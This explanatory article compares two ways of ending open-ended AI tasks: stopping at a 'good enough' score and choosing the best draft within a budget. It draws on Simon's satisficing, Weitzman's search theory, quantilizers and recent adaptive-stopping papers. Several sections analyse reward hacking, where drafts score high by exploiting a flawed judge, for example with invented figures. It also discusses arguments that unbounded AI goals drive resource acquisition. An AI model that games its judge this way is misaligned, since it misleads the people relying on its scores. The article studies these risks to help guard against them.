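# Stopping at "good enough" or delivering the best within a budget: two ways to end open-ended AI tasks

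## Ending work that has no natural end

A stopping rule is the condition under which a worker, human or machine, stops and hands over a result. Many tasks come with one, but writing, design and much research do not, so whoever gives such a task to an AI system has to choose one. Commonly, the system either stops as soon as it has a good enough result, or works until a fixed budget runs out and then hands over the best result it has.

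In an invented example, a charity wants a two-page summary of a long grant application for a committee that has no time to read all of it. One AI system writes the summary, and a second scores each draft from 0 to 10. With the instruction "stop at 8", the first system writes drafts that score 6.4, 7.3, 6.9 and 8.2, and the committee gets the fourth. With the instruction "best of 20 drafts", the same system writes sixteen more. The thirteenth draft scores highest, at 9.1, so the committee gets that one.

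Like an essay, a design or a search for a better program, the summary is an *open-ended task*, one whose result could always be improved. Each attempt is a *draft*. The *generator* is the model or agent that produces drafts, and the *judge* is whatever scores them. Here the judge is a language model with a rubric (a written list of what earns points). Elsewhere it may be a reward model (a network that predicts how people would rate an output), a test suite that runs a program and counts its failures, or a person. The score is only an estimate of *true quality*, which is how good a draft is by the standard the user cares about, in this case whether the committee correctly understands the application.

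A *threshold rule*, such as "stop at 8", ends the work as soon as a draft's score reaches the *bar*, the score that counts as good enough, and delivers that draft. How long this takes depends on the *pass rate*, the share of the generator's drafts on the task that reach the bar. If one draft in four scores 8 or more, the work usually ends within a handful of drafts, but if no draft ever does, the work never ends. A *budget rule* ends the work when a fixed amount of time, compute or drafts has been used, and delivers the highest-scoring draft. The simplest budget rule is *best-of-N*, in which the budget is N independent drafts, as in "best of 20 drafts". A *capped threshold rule* combines the two kinds of rule, for example by stopping at the first draft that reaches 8, or after the twentieth if none has.

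An *exploit* is a draft that scores high because of a flaw in the judge rather than because it is good. For example, if the rubric gives points for concrete outcomes and the judge does not check the figures in a summary against those in the application, a draft with an invented "40 percent fall in school dropout" might score 9.4. A generator that writes enough drafts may produce an exploit by chance, without anyone planning it.

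### Why sorting stops and writing does not

A program that sorts a thousand names alphabetically doesn't need a quality bar or a budget. The list is sorted when no name belongs before the one preceding it, which takes 999 comparisons to check. Once the list passes, there is nothing left to improve. The check also tests exactly what the user wants, so there is no gap between score and true quality to exploit.

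The grant summary lacks both of these features. No test shows that a summary is finished. Even a score of 10 would not, because 10 is only the top of the judge's scale, and two drafts with that score can still differ in how well they serve the committee. The judge may also score any draft wrongly.

A task can be open-ended even when its results can be judged accurately. In a search for a faster program, for example, a clock measures speed quite accurately but cannot show that no faster program exists. A better judge would therefore not remove the need for a stopping rule, though bad judging does change how much the choice of rule matters.

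### Simon's acceptable price

The best-known source for the idea of stopping at "good enough" is an economics paper, Herbert Simon's *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955). Simon wanted to replace "economic man", the decision maker of textbook theory who surveys his options and computes the best one. According to Simon, this person must put a definite value on every possible outcome, rank any two outcomes consistently, and know what each option leads to, or at least the probability of each outcome. Simon saw a "complete lack of evidence" that people do or can do these computations in complex situations.

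Simon's replacement starts with a cruder scale, on which an outcome is either satisfactory or unsatisfactory. Psychologists call the boundary between the two the aspiration level. In Simon's example, a homeowner decides that $15,000 is an acceptable price for his house. Offers arrive one at a time, and he must accept or refuse each before the next comes in. He accepts the first offer of at least $15,000. This is a threshold rule with the price as the score.

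Simon himself raised the obvious objection that any sensible seller would rather have $25,000 than $16,000, even if both are satisfactory. One of his replies was that the seller may never have both offers at once. Another was that extra money may matter less as the price rises, in which case rating offers only as satisfactory or unsatisfactory is a fair approximation to a finer scale.

Only the point about diminishing value carries over well to AI drafts. A buyer whom the house's owner turns away may never come back, but the system can return to a saved draft that scored 7.9 at any time. Best-of-N depends on this, because it chooses among drafts after they have all been written. When drafts are saved, the case for stopping early has to rest on something else, such as the resources further drafts would use, or the suspicion that a summary scoring 9.1 serves the committee no better than one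 scoring 8.2.

The cruder scale greatly reduces the search needed. Simon tried it on two chess positions from the middle of a game, where sixteen moves, eight by each side, allow about $10^{24}$ legal continuations. He looked for a clearly won position and then for a move that would lead there against any reply, which cut the number of lines to examine to below 100 in each case. He drew a parallel with linear programming, the mathematics of planning under constraints, which separates finding a *feasible* plan from finding an *optimal* one. If the planner asks only that the pay-off exceed some given amount, that amount becomes one more constraint, and once a plan meets it nobody has to find out whether a better one exists. A bar likewise gives the grant summary an end point that a program can check. This makes the task a little like sorting a list alphabetically, except that somebody has to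 choose the bar of 8.

Simon had two accounts of where the number comes from. In the informal one, the aspiration level rises when experience shows that satisfactory options are easy to find and falls when it shows they are hard to find. In an appendix, he worked out the best possible acceptance price for the house, assuming that the owner will sell for certain on a known last day and knows the probability of every offer on every day. On any earlier day, the owner's acceptance price should equal the amount he can expect to receive if he refuses everything that day and sets his later prices in the best way. If waiting for the last day would bring in $14,000 on average, he should refuse anything lower the day before, and he can work backward from there to the start. Simon pointed out that this method requires virtually complete information about future offers. A seller without that information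 will start with a high price and adjust it as offers come in.

Simon used the word "satisfice" in 1956, not in the 1955 paper. It appears in a companion paper on the environments in which organisms make choices, which concluded that organisms adapt well enough to satisfice but generally do not optimize. Both papers treat satisficing as an answer to limited knowledge and computation. Simon argued that if the seller knew what searching would cost and yield, one could calculate exactly how persistent he should be, but that in general he does not know these things.

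An AI system's operator is better off in one respect, because they usually know what another draft costs. But they seldom know how much another half point on the judge's scale is worth. They also can't be sure that a summary with a score of 8 is good, whereas the house seller knew that a $16,000 offer would bring in $16,000. Simon came closest to addressing this problem in his chess example. A player can't tell which positions are objectively won, only which ones look clearly won, so satisficing works only if the player's eye for them is reasonably sensitive. But Simon did not offer satisficing as a remedy for a judge's errors, so recommending a "good enough" threshold for that purpose requires a separate argument.

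### Bounded tasks and AI safety

The end of a task also matters for AI safety, because many of the older arguments about dangerous AI concern systems whose goals have no limit. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) recounts that the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky remarked around 1990 that a goal as narrow as playing the best possible game of chess could give a system reason to convert all accessible resources into chess-playing machinery. The philosopher Nick Bostrom later generalised the point, arguing that capable agents are likely to preserve themselves and acquire resources because doing so helps them achieve a wide range of final goals.

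Drexler replies that this holds for goals of indefinite scope and duration, and that useful work rarely has such goals. He describes advanced AI as a collection of services, each of which should deliver "bounded results with bounded resources in bounded times". *AI Services (CAIS)*, an entry on LessWrong, the discussion forum where much of this debate took place, uses that phrase to define an AI service. Drexler's standard example is a translation system, which has no goal beyond translating the text it is given, however much intelligence that takes. Gathering resources for the long term would be a waste in such a task. Drexler argues that strong optimization can even make such a system safer by narrowing what it can do, just as optimizing a race car leaves it unable to carry a load of passengers. For this to work, the system's objective must have limits in space, time and scope, and the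 designers must penalize the system for its resource use and side effects.

Drexler writes that essentially all practical tasks "are (or can be)" naturally bounded in scope and duration. Open-ended tasks belong in the "can be" group, because they fit his description of a service only after somebody has imposed an end on them. A translator, for example, could polish a sentence for as long as anyone could polish a grant summary, but the translation system makes one pass and stops because an engineer decided that it should. Drexler does acknowledge that human-like tasks are "often ill-defined and open-ended". He answers that a system can learn its skills through open-ended exploration and then apply them to bounded jobs, but this is a point about training and doesn't address when to stop work on a given job.

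Each rule leaves out part of Drexler's phrase. Minsky's chess player is dangerous because it combines "best possible" with unlimited means. A threshold rule removes "best possible" but doesn't limit the means, so a system that has to reach 8 on a task where its pass rate is close to zero can use any amount of compute trying. A budget rule limits the means, but the system still pushes for the highest score it can reach in twenty drafts. A capped threshold rule limits both. These omissions matter little for a grant summary, but the same two rules can end a week of autonomous programming, where either omission can matter a good deal more.

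### Many ways to be a satisficer

AI safety researchers adopted Simon's term "satisficer" for a related purpose. *Defining a limited satisficer*, a short LessWrong post by Stuart Armstrong (2015), starts from the intuition that a satisficer makes the least effort needed to reach its goal and leaves the rest of the world alone. Armstrong argued that ordinary definitions do not guarantee this, so anyone who wants the property has to write it into the definition. His own definition focuses on low impact rather than on a threshold. For example, the existence of a limited satisficer should make little difference to what other agents can achieve, and it should not cause large changes for small gains. He also noted that people normally set a satisficer's threshold according to how hard the problem is, and he wanted to automate that step too.

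In the comments, one reader objected that the post never mentioned a threshold and gave what he took to be the traditional definition. Under that definition, a satisficer considers solutions in a sequence and stops at the first solution $x$ with $u(x) \geq u_0$, where $u(x)$ measures how desirable $x$ is and $u_0$ is the threshold. In the grant example, the judge is the function $u$, the bar is the threshold, and the order in which the drafts appear is the sequence.

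The order in which a system considers solutions matters a good deal. The reader called a satisficer well-behaved if it considers solutions roughly in order of increasing effort and side effects. To get the right amount of light in a room, it would try the curtains early, a sun-blocking satellite much later, and destroying the sun so late that it would almost certainly never get there. Another reader objected that without such an order, a system that would accept "make 10 paperclips" might equally well accept "make 10 paperclips and kill all humans" if that came up first in the search. Independent drafts from a language model are not ordered by harmfulness, so a bar does not by itself give the writer of the grant summary this protection.

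The reader who raised the paperclips also listed possible designs for a satisficer, including both rules from the grant example. If the designer knows something about the maximum of $u$, the system can run a maximizing algorithm and stop at a threshold, say 90 percent of the maximum, or stop once it has probably reached the threshold. It can also continue past the threshold while further search takes few resources. If the designer knows little about the maximum, "we can't very well have a predefined threshold", and the reader proposed running for $N$ steps and choosing the best value found, or stopping after a certain time without improvement. Another option is to accept the first solution that meets the constraints when search takes many resources.

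The reader observed in *Defining a limited satisficer* that all of these are optimization algorithms with different stopping conditions, and that they may share an optimizer's faults. A system with a quality bar may therefore not be a different, safer kind of system from one with a budget. In the grant example, the generator and the judge are the same under both instructions, which differ only in when the work stops and which draft is chosen.

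The list does not determine which design is preferable. For the charity, that depends on which rule is harder to exploit, whether by accident or by a system that knows how its work will end. It also depends on which rule is easier to set. Setting a bar requires some idea of what scores are achievable, while setting a budget requires some idea of what further drafts are worth. Finally, it depends on what each rule delivers when the judge of a grant summary is wrong, as it sometimes will be.

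## How the two rules work when the score is accurate

Suppose for now that the judge is never wrong, so a draft's score is its true quality. Then no draft can be an exploit, and the rules differ only in how well they use the drafts the operator pays for.

Written as procedures, both rules are short. A threshold rule needs a task, a generator, a judge and a bar $t$:

1. Produce a draft and score it.
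2. If the score is at least $t$, deliver the draft and stop.
3. Otherwise, return to step 1.

Best-of-N needs a task, a generator, a judge and a number of drafts $N$:

1. Produce a draft and score it.
2. Save the draft if it is the first, or if it scores higher than the saved one.
3. After $N$ drafts, deliver the saved draft and stop. Otherwise, return to step 1.

Best-of-N only compares drafts with each other, so it picks the same grant summary whether the judge scores out of 10 or out of 100. A threshold rule compares each score with a fixed number, so whoever sets the threshold has to know the scale, which with some judges differs from prompt to prompt. With enough hardware, an operator using best-of-N can generate all $N$ drafts at once, but under a threshold rule the system needs each draft's score before it can decide whether to generate another.

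### The best bar

Economists worked out where to set the bar for "good enough" in a problem that Weitzman (1979) named after Pandora in *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative*. Pandora faces a row of closed boxes, each with a reward of unknown size. She pays a fee for every box she opens, can stop whenever she likes, and keeps only the largest reward she has found. For an AI system, each draft is a box, its quality is the reward, and the cost of generating and scoring it is the fee. Independent drafts from one generator are the simple case in which all the boxes are alike.

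Let $c$ be the cost of one draft, in the same units as quality. If $c$ is 0.05, another draft is worth paying for only if it raises quality by at least 0.05 on average. Suppose the best draft so far has quality $y$ and the next will have quality $v$, which nobody knows yet. If $v$ is lower than $y$, the new draft changes nothing, because the system still has the old one. If $v$ is higher, the gain is $v - y$. Mathematicians write this gain as $(v-y)^+$, meaning $v-y$ when that is positive and zero otherwise. Its average, $E[(v-y)^+]$, shrinks as $y$ rises, because a good draft is harder to beat. The best bar is the value $t$ at which the average gain exactly covers the cost:

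$$E[(v-t)^+] = c$$

Weitzman calls this value the reservation price.

The rule is optimal even though the formula considers only the next draft. If the best draft so far is below $t$, the expected improvement from one more draft is worth more than the resources it takes, so the system should continue. If the best draft is at or above $t$, another draft isn't worth the resources on average. The same is true of every later draft, because the quality of the saved draft can never fall, so no plan involving several more drafts is worthwhile either. The threshold $t$ stays the same throughout the run because the system saves its drafts, whereas Simon's homeowner has to accept less as the last day approaches.

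Only drafts better than $t$ affect the formula. Two generators whose best drafts are equally good and equally common should therefore have the same bar, even if one's failures are unusable and the other's are merely dull. A wider spread at the top raises the bar. Weitzman illustrates this with a research department that can develop two technologies but will use only one. Alpha will save 100 or 55, with equal probability. Omega will save 240 with probability 0.2 and otherwise nothing. Alpha is cheaper and quicker to develop and has the higher average payoff, yet the department does slightly better by starting with omega (an expected value of 56.3 against 55.9), since it can still turn to alpha if omega fails. Similarly, an operator with two models may do well to try the more erratic one first.

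The formula is simple when a draft either succeeds or fails, like a program that must pass every test. If a success is worth $R$ and has probability $p$, the reservation price is $R - c/p$, where $c/p$ is the average cost of one success. The search is worth starting if $R$ is larger than $c/p$, and it should end with the first success. Best-of-N would keep generating programs after that, even though they cannot improve on the one already found.

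### Twenty drafts, spent two ways

For a task with finer gradations, suppose draft quality follows an exponential distribution with mean 1. Most drafts are then ordinary and a few are excellent. The share of drafts above any level $x$ is $e^{-x}$, so 37 percent are above 1 and 5 percent are above 3. Each draft costs 0.05.

In an exponential distribution, the drafts that clear a bar $t$ exceed it by 1 on average, whatever $t$ is. The expected gain over $t$ is therefore the pass rate times 1, or $e^{-t}$. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives $t = \ln 20$, or about 3.0. The pass rate is then 5 percent, so the threshold rule takes 20 drafts on average and delivers a draft with an average quality of about 4.0. Subtracting 0.05 for each of the 20 drafts leaves a net value of about 3.0, the same as the bar. Weitzman points out that with an endless supply of identical boxes, the reservation price always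 equals the expected net value of the best search strategy.

Best-of-20 also costs 1.0. The expected quality of the best of $N$ exponential drafts is $1 + \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{3} + \dots + \frac{1}{N}$, which is about 3.6 for 20 drafts, so the net value is about 2.6. No other fixed number of drafts gives a higher net value at this cost per draft, because the twentieth draft adds exactly $\frac{1}{20}$, or 0.05, which equals its cost, and every later draft adds less than it costs. Best-of-N needs 30 drafts to match the threshold rule's average quality of 4.0.

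The threshold rule does better because it stops early when a good draft comes early, which leaves more drafts for the runs that start with bad luck. The table below separates runs in which at least one of the first 20 drafts reaches 3.0 from runs in which none does.

| First 20 drafts | Share of runs | Threshold rule: average drafts | Threshold rule: average quality | Best-of-20: average quality |
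|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least one reaches 3.0 | 64% | 9 | 4.0 | 4.2 |
| None reaches 3.0 | 36% | 40 | 4.0 | 2.4 |
| All runs | 100% | 20 | 4.0 | 3.6 |

In the lucky runs, best-of-20 uses eleven more drafts than the threshold rule, which cost about 0.56 and raise quality by only about 0.25. In the unlucky runs, the threshold rule uses 20 more drafts on average, which cost 1.0 and raise quality by about 1.6. Given the same sequence of drafts, the two rules deliver the same draft about half the time. The threshold rule delivers a better one in 36 percent of runs, and best-of-20 does in about 14 percent.

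The threshold rule's advantage doesn't depend on quality being exponentially distributed. If quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the bar is 0.95, the rule again takes 20 drafts on average, and it delivers an average quality of 0.975. Best-of-N needs 39 drafts to match that. More generally, Weitzman's proof covers any known distribution of quality. With a perfect judge and independent drafts, no fixed number of drafts can give a higher average net value than the optimal bar.

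### An unpredictable bill

Although this average is better, nobody can predict how many drafts a single run will need. In the exponential example, half of all runs end within 14 drafts, but 36 percent need more than 20, about 5 percent need more than 60, and one in 170 needs more than 100. A run that hasn't succeeded after 60 drafts still needs 20 more on average, because each new draft has the same 5 percent chance of success as the first.

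An operator who needs a thousand summaries and stops each one at "good enough" can expect to pay for about 20,000 drafts. The total will usually be within a few percent of that, because short and long runs even out. A charity that needs only one summary before a committee meeting can't predict its cost as closely, because its single run could be short or long. With best-of-20, it would know the exact cost but not the quality of the summary.

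A bar can also be wrong for the task. Suppose the operator sets it at 3.0, expecting a mean quality of 1, but this application is harder to summarize and the mean is only 0.5. The pass rate then falls from one in 20 to one in 400, so the system produces 400 drafts on average, at a cost of 20, to deliver a summary of quality 3.5. The right bar would have been about 1.15, which takes ten drafts on average. Best-of-20 does much better under the same misjudgment, since it still costs 1.0 and delivers about 1.8. If no draft can reach 3.0, the threshold rule never stops.

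### Diminishing returns and known cutoffs

Under a budget rule, each further draft raises the expected best score by less than the one before. In the exponential example, the expected best score is 2.9 after 10 drafts, 3.6 after 20, 4.3 after 40 and 5.0 after 80, so each doubling of the budget adds about 0.7.

Dean and Boddy described this pattern in general terms in *An Analysis of Time-Dependent Planning* (1988), a paper on robot planning. They imagined a robot that has to identify objects on a conveyor belt before they reach the end. The longer it analyzes an image, the more likely it is to be right, but objects arrive irregularly and the belt may speed up. The robot needs what they named *anytime algorithms*, which give an answer whenever they are stopped and better answers the longer they run. Dean and Boddy plotted the value of the answer against computing time and defined diminishing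 returns as a curve that keeps rising but never gets steeper. They contrasted this with a procedure that yields all its value at once, when it finishes.

They also worked out how to divide one processor's time among several problems with diminishing returns. Each small slice of time should go to the problem whose curve is steepest at that point. An operator with ten summaries to write and a budget of 200 drafts should therefore give the next draft to the summary it is likely to improve most. Giving each summary twenty drafts is the right split only if all ten curves are alike.

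How a system should use its budget also depends on whether it knows the cutoff in advance. Bernstein, Perkins and colleagues (2002), in *Scheduling Contract Algorithms on Multiple Processors*, distinguish two kinds of anytime algorithm. An *interruptible algorithm* can return a result at any moment, while a *contract algorithm* has to know at the start how long it has and may have no result until that time is up. Best-of-N is interruptible once the first draft is finished, because the system keeps the best draft so far. A system that has an hour for the grant summary might instead read for half an hour, outline for ten minutes and then write a single version. That may be a better use of the hour, but the system will have no draft to deliver if the committee asks for the summary after 35 minutes.

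A contract algorithm can also be used when nobody knows the cutoff, but it then needs more time to reach the same result. In *Composing Real-Time Systems*, Russell and Zilberstein (1991) proposed running it repeatedly with time limits of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and returning the latest finished result when interrupted. Bernstein and colleagues explain that the longest finished run always takes up at least a quarter of the total time elapsed. The worst time for an interruption is just before a run ends. Just before the end of an 8-minute run, for example, nearly 15 minutes have passed and the latest finished result took 4 minutes to produce. Later work proved that no other schedule on one processor guarantees more than a quarter. Bernstein and colleagues showed that with $m$ processors, the lowest ratio of elapsed time to longest finished run that a schedule can guarantee is $(m+1)^{(m+1)/m}/m$.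 This is 4 for one processor and about 2.6 for two, and it approaches 1 as processors are added.

A budget rule sets a fixed cutoff, so the system can plan its work around the time available. Under a threshold rule, the run ends whenever a draft passes, so the system can plan each draft but not the whole run. Counting independent drafts does not show this advantage of budget rules.

### Learning the bar from the drafts

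Weitzman's formula assumes that the searcher already knows the distribution of rewards, and he noted that his model leaves out learning about it during the search. This is a serious gap for language models, because nobody knows how good a model's drafts on a new prompt will be until it has written some. Two papers from October 2025 address this gap.

In *Optimal Stopping vs Best-Of-N for Inference Time Optimization*, Kalayci, Raman and Dughmi (2025) estimate the bar $t$ as the drafts come in. Their algorithm stops only when the best draft so far beats an upper confidence bound on $t$, an estimate that the true value is unlikely to exceed. This bound starts well above $t$ and falls with more drafts, so the algorithm is more likely to stop too late than too early. In the exponential case with mean $\mu$, the best bar is $\mu \ln(\mu/c)$, so an upper bound on the mean gives an upper bound on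 the bar. They prove that, as long as the confidence bounds hold, the expected loss compared with Weitzman's rule under full knowledge is at most about $\mu$, up to logarithmic factors.

That guarantee is loose with only tens of drafts. At 95 percent confidence, their formula raises the estimated mean by half for more than the first 300 drafts. In the example above, this would raise the bar from 3.0 to 5.1, which only about one draft in 160 reaches. In practice, they treat the confidence level as a setting to tune.

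The version for language models first collects a minimum number of drafts. It then fits an exponential curve to a transformed version of the scores above the median, since the lower tail doesn't affect the bar. It recalculates the bar after every new draft. To make costs comparable across prompts, it converts each score into an "acceptance rate", which is 1 for any draft at or above the estimated 99th percentile for that prompt and lower for weaker drafts.

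The test of the adaptive method used 100 prompts from AlpacaFarm, a set of instructions for chatbots, and 100 from HH-RLHF, a set of conversations about helpfulness and harmlessness. Four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters answered each prompt 960 times, and two reward models scored the answers. For target acceptance rates of 0.75 and above, the adaptive method needed 15 to 35 percent fewer drafts than best-of-N to reach the same rate, and the savings grew as the target rose. In a separate test where both methods used the same number of drafts on average, the adaptive method won more than 54 percent of comparisons at most cost settings, with ties counting as half a win. In the exponential example, where the bar is known from the start, the corresponding figure is 61 percent.

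These results are more impressive than they look because Kalayci and colleagues chose the competing $N$ separately for each prompt. An operator who uses best-of-N normally picks one number for all prompts, and so wastes drafts on easy prompts and runs short on hard ones. Best-of-N did not have this problem in their comparison, so the savings come only from adjusting to how lucky the drafts for each prompt turn out to be. The savings are also consistent with the exponential example, where the threshold rule needs 20 drafts instead of 30, a third fewer.

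The other method, *BEACON* (Wan, Xu and colleagues, 2025), is Bayesian. It assumes that the scores on a prompt follow a normal distribution with unknown mean and spread. It generates three drafts to estimate both, then updates the estimates after each further draft. To decide whether another draft is worth generating, it measures how far the best score lies above the mean, in units of the spread, and looks up the result in a precomputed table. It stops early when scores cluster together and continues when they are scattered. BEACON is therefore a threshold rule with a cap of 32 drafts and a bar that moves as the estimates change. It also tends to stop when all the scores are low, whereas a fixed bar would keep the system generating drafts that are unlikely to reach it.

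The next table compares BEACON with best-of-32. Both use the same reward model, Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward, to score answers. The mathematics figures are percentages of correct answers on three sets of competition-style problems. The instruction figures are win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, which compares a model's answers with GPT-4's.

| Model | Task | Best-of-32 | BEACON | BEACON's average drafts |
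|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | Mathematics | 33.4 | 32.8 | 15.8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Instructions | 25.0 | 23.5 | 14.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Mathematics | 55.2 | 54.0 | 6.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Instructions | 36.0 | 33.5 | 7.8 |
| Grok 3 Mini | Mathematics | 95.5 | 94.8 | 5.0 |
| Grok 3 Mini | Instructions | 94.0 | 92.8 | 4.0 |

BEACON used 51 to 88 percent fewer drafts, and its results were 0.6 to 2.5 points lower. Wan and colleagues summarize this as up to 80 percent fewer drafts with quality maintained, which slightly overstates the quality. The savings look large partly because the baseline of 32 drafts is high. Best-of-8 would save 75 percent of those drafts and, because returns diminish, would probably lose little on many prompts. A fairer test gives both methods the same average number of drafts, and Wan and colleagues report that BEACON then had higher accuracy and reward. Some of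 this gain comes from moving drafts from prompts with consistent scores to prompts with scattered ones, which was not the case in the comparison by Kalayci and colleagues.

Stopping early saves computation but not necessarily time, because BEACON has to wait for each draft's score before deciding whether to generate another. Wan and colleagues reduced the delay by having the model generate drafts in batches. On mathematics problems with Llama 3.2, batches of four made the process 2.3 times as fast and raised the average number of drafts from 15.8 to 17.2. Batches of eight made it 2.9 times as fast and raised the average to 19.4.

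Both papers measure success mainly by the reward model's score. Kalayci and colleagues use no other measure in their experiments, so their savings would look the same even if their reward models favored long or flattering answers. Wan and colleagues also check whether mathematics answers are correct, but BEACON maximizes score minus cost, and they acknowledge that its stopping decisions are optimal only if the reward model is accurate. One of their results suggests that it sometimes isn't. When a different reward model, Skywork-Llama-3.1-8B, scored Llama's mathematics answers, best-of-32 had the higher average reward (1.72 against 1.66), but BEACON got more answers right (32.0 percent against 31.0) with half as many drafts. The one-point gap may be noise, but if the reward model always ranked right answers above wrong ones, more drafts could never lower the expected share of right answers.

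## What scoring errors do to each rule

When the judge can be wrong, a higher score doesn't guarantee a better draft, and selecting strongly for high scores may favor drafts the judge has overrated. If the drafts are still independent, so that earlier scores don't affect later drafts, the quality of the draft each rule delivers depends on how good the high-scoring drafts really are.

### One curve for both rules

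A summary's *score quantile* $u$ is the share of the generator's possible summaries that score lower than it does, so a summary at $u = 0.99$ scores higher than 99 percent of them. $Q(u)$ is the average true quality of summaries at quantile $u$. With an accurate judge, $Q$ rises from $u = 0$ to $u = 1$. If the scores are pure noise, $Q$ is flat. If the judge gives top scores to summaries with invented figures, $Q$ may rise over most of the range and then drop close to $u = 1$, where those summaries rank.

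Best-of-N delivers a draft below quantile $u$ only if all $N$ drafts fall below it, which has probability $u^N$. The quantile of the delivered draft therefore has density $Nu^{N-1}$, and its expected quality is

$$\int_0^1 Q(u)\,N u^{N-1}\,du$$

*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) bases its analysis of best-of-N on this formula, which gives every draft some weight but puts most of it on those near the top.

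A threshold rule whose bar lets through the top fraction $q$ of drafts delivers whichever of them comes first. It has no preference among them, so its expected quality is the plain average of $Q$ over that fraction:

$$\frac{1}{q}\int_{1-q}^{1} Q(u)\,du$$

Here $q$ is the pass rate, and the rule uses $1/q$ drafts on average.

### Equal cost and equal divergence

With $N = 64$ and $q = 1/64$, both rules use 64 drafts on average. Best-of-64 delivers a draft from the top 1 percent of scores in 47 percent of runs, compared with 64 percent for the threshold rule. In 37 percent of runs, best-of-64 delivers a draft below the threshold rule's bar because none of its 64 drafts reaches it.

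This is why the threshold rule did better in the examples with a perfect judge. If $Q$ keeps rising up to the highest percentile, putting more weight at the top gives better drafts. But suppose $Q$ equals 1 up to the 99th percentile and 0 above it, because every draft in the top 1 percent is an exploit. Best-of-64 then delivers an average quality of 0.53, and the threshold rule delivers 0.36.

Researchers often compare selection methods by how far they move the output away from the generator's usual behavior, rather than by cost. The usual measure is the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*. If the generator writes draft $x$ with probability $P_0(x)$ and the system delivers it with probability $P(x)$, the divergence is

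$$D = \sum_x P(x) \log \frac{P(x)}{P_0(x)}$$

with natural logarithms. It is zero if the system behaves exactly like the generator, and it grows as the system favors drafts that the generator rarely writes. The threshold rule makes every passing draft $1/q$ times as likely, so its divergence is $\log(1/q)$. For best-of-N the divergence is $\log N - (N-1)/N$, which for large $N$ is nearly 1 below $\log N$. A threshold rule with the same divergence as best-of-64 accepts the top 4.2 percent of drafts.

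| | Best-of-64 | Accept top 1/64 | Accept top 4.2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average drafts | 64 | 64 | 24 |
| KL divergence | 3.17 | 4.16 | 3.17 |
| Deliveries from top 1% of scores | 47% | 64% | 24% |
| Deliveries from top 0.1% of scores | 6.2% | 6.4% | 2.4% |

The threshold rule relies more on the highest scores than the best-within-budget rule does when the two use equal resources, but less when their divergence is equal.

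Equal divergence is not necessarily the fairer comparison. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) compared best-of-N with reinforcement learning, which trains the generator to score higher. They found that reinforcement learning diverged far more for a similar effect on quality, and concluded that KL divergence should not be used to compare different methods.

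A small divergence can also come with a large risk. Suppose the generator writes a particular exploit once in a billion drafts. A system that delivers this exploit 1 percent of the time, and otherwise behaves like the generator, has a divergence of about 0.15. Best-of-2 has a larger divergence, 0.19, but can at most double the exploit's probability, while this system makes it ten million times as likely. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove more generally that if very high scores are common enough, a system can reach any average score with a divergence arbitrarily close to zero.

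### A ceiling on rare drafts

Both stopping rules cap how much more likely any draft can become, which a limit on KL divergence does not do. Since $Nu^{N-1}$ is never more than $N$, best-of-N multiplies the probability of any draft by at most $N$. The threshold rule multiplies it by $1/q$ if the draft passes and by zero if it fails. Suppose one draft in 10,000 would seriously mislead the committee. Best-of-20 and a threshold that one draft in 20 passes each have at most a 1-in-500 chance per run of delivering such a draft, however highly the judge scores it.

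This is the guarantee behind *quantilizers*, which Jessica Taylor proposed at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) as a safer alternative to AI systems that maximize a goal. A quantilizer starts from a distribution of ordinary actions, such as those a human might take, and picks at random from the top few percent by expected utility. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains that, for any harm the utility function leaves out, choosing from the top 10 percent causes at most 10 times as much expected harm as acting from the original distribution, and choosing from the top 1 percent at most 100 times as much. A threshold rule that always accepts the top tenth of drafts is a quantilizer, with the generator supplying the ordinary actions.

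Taylor also showed that quantilizing is optimal among strategies with this kind of limit on harm. For drafts, no rule with a ceiling of 20 can get a higher average score than accepting the top twentieth, because that rule applies the full multiplier to the best-scoring drafts and rejects the rest. Best-of-20 has the same ceiling but reaches it only at the very top of the scale. In the exponential example, accepting the top twentieth gave an average of 4.0, compared with 3.6 for best-of-20.

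The ceiling partly addresses the worry that a satisficer might accept "make 10 paperclips and kill all humans", because a plan that the generator almost never proposes remains unlikely after selection. But a ceiling of 64 gives little protection if one in 200 of the generator's drafts is an exploit. MIRI also notes that quantilizers depend strongly on the choice of the original distribution and do badly when they act repeatedly.

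A quantilizer fixes $q$, but an operator who says "stop at 8" fixes a score, so both the pass rate and the ceiling depend on the task.

### Exploits on easy and hard tasks

Suppose that on every task, 0.5 percent of the generator's drafts are exploits, and that an exploit outscores every honest draft. Best-of-10 then delivers an exploit whenever at least one of the ten drafts is one. The chance of this is $1 - 0.995^{10}$, or 4.9 percent, no matter how hard the task is.

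With a fixed bar and no cap, the run ends at the first draft that passes, so the risk of delivering an exploit is the share of passing drafts that are exploits. The table's first column gives honest passing drafts as a share of all drafts.

| Honest drafts that pass | Average drafts with fixed bar | Exploit delivered by fixed bar | Exploit delivered by best-of-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 49.5% | 2 | 1% | 4.9% |
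| 9.5% | 10 | 5% | 4.9% |
| 0.5% | 100 | 50% | 4.9% |
| 0% | 200 | 100% | 4.9% |

The fixed bar is safer on the easy task and much worse on the hard ones. In the last row, no honest draft can pass, so the system keeps writing until it happens to produce an exploit. Without exploits, the run would never end and the operator would notice. Instead, the system delivers a summary with an excellent score after about 200 drafts, and the operator can't tell from the score that anything went wrong. Capping the number of drafts limits this risk.

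In this example, the fixed bar's risk equals the exploit rate times the average number of drafts. A bar is therefore dangerous on a hard task because the search is long, and a budget rule with as many drafts would have a similar problem. Best-of-200 delivers an exploit 63 percent of the time. Best-of-10 is safer on hard tasks because it stops after ten drafts and delivers an honest summary, though that summary may not be very good.

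The result for the easy task depends on the assumption that exploits outscore everything. Suppose instead that they only just clear the bar and score below every honest draft that passes. The fixed bar's figures stay the same, because a threshold rule accepts any passing draft, however narrowly it passes. Best-of-N compares scores, so best-of-10 now delivers an exploit only if no honest draft outscores it. Its risk falls to 0.01 percent on the easiest task, 2 percent on the second and 4.7 percent on the third. This makes it safer than the fixed bar on every row, including the last, where it is safer under either assumption.

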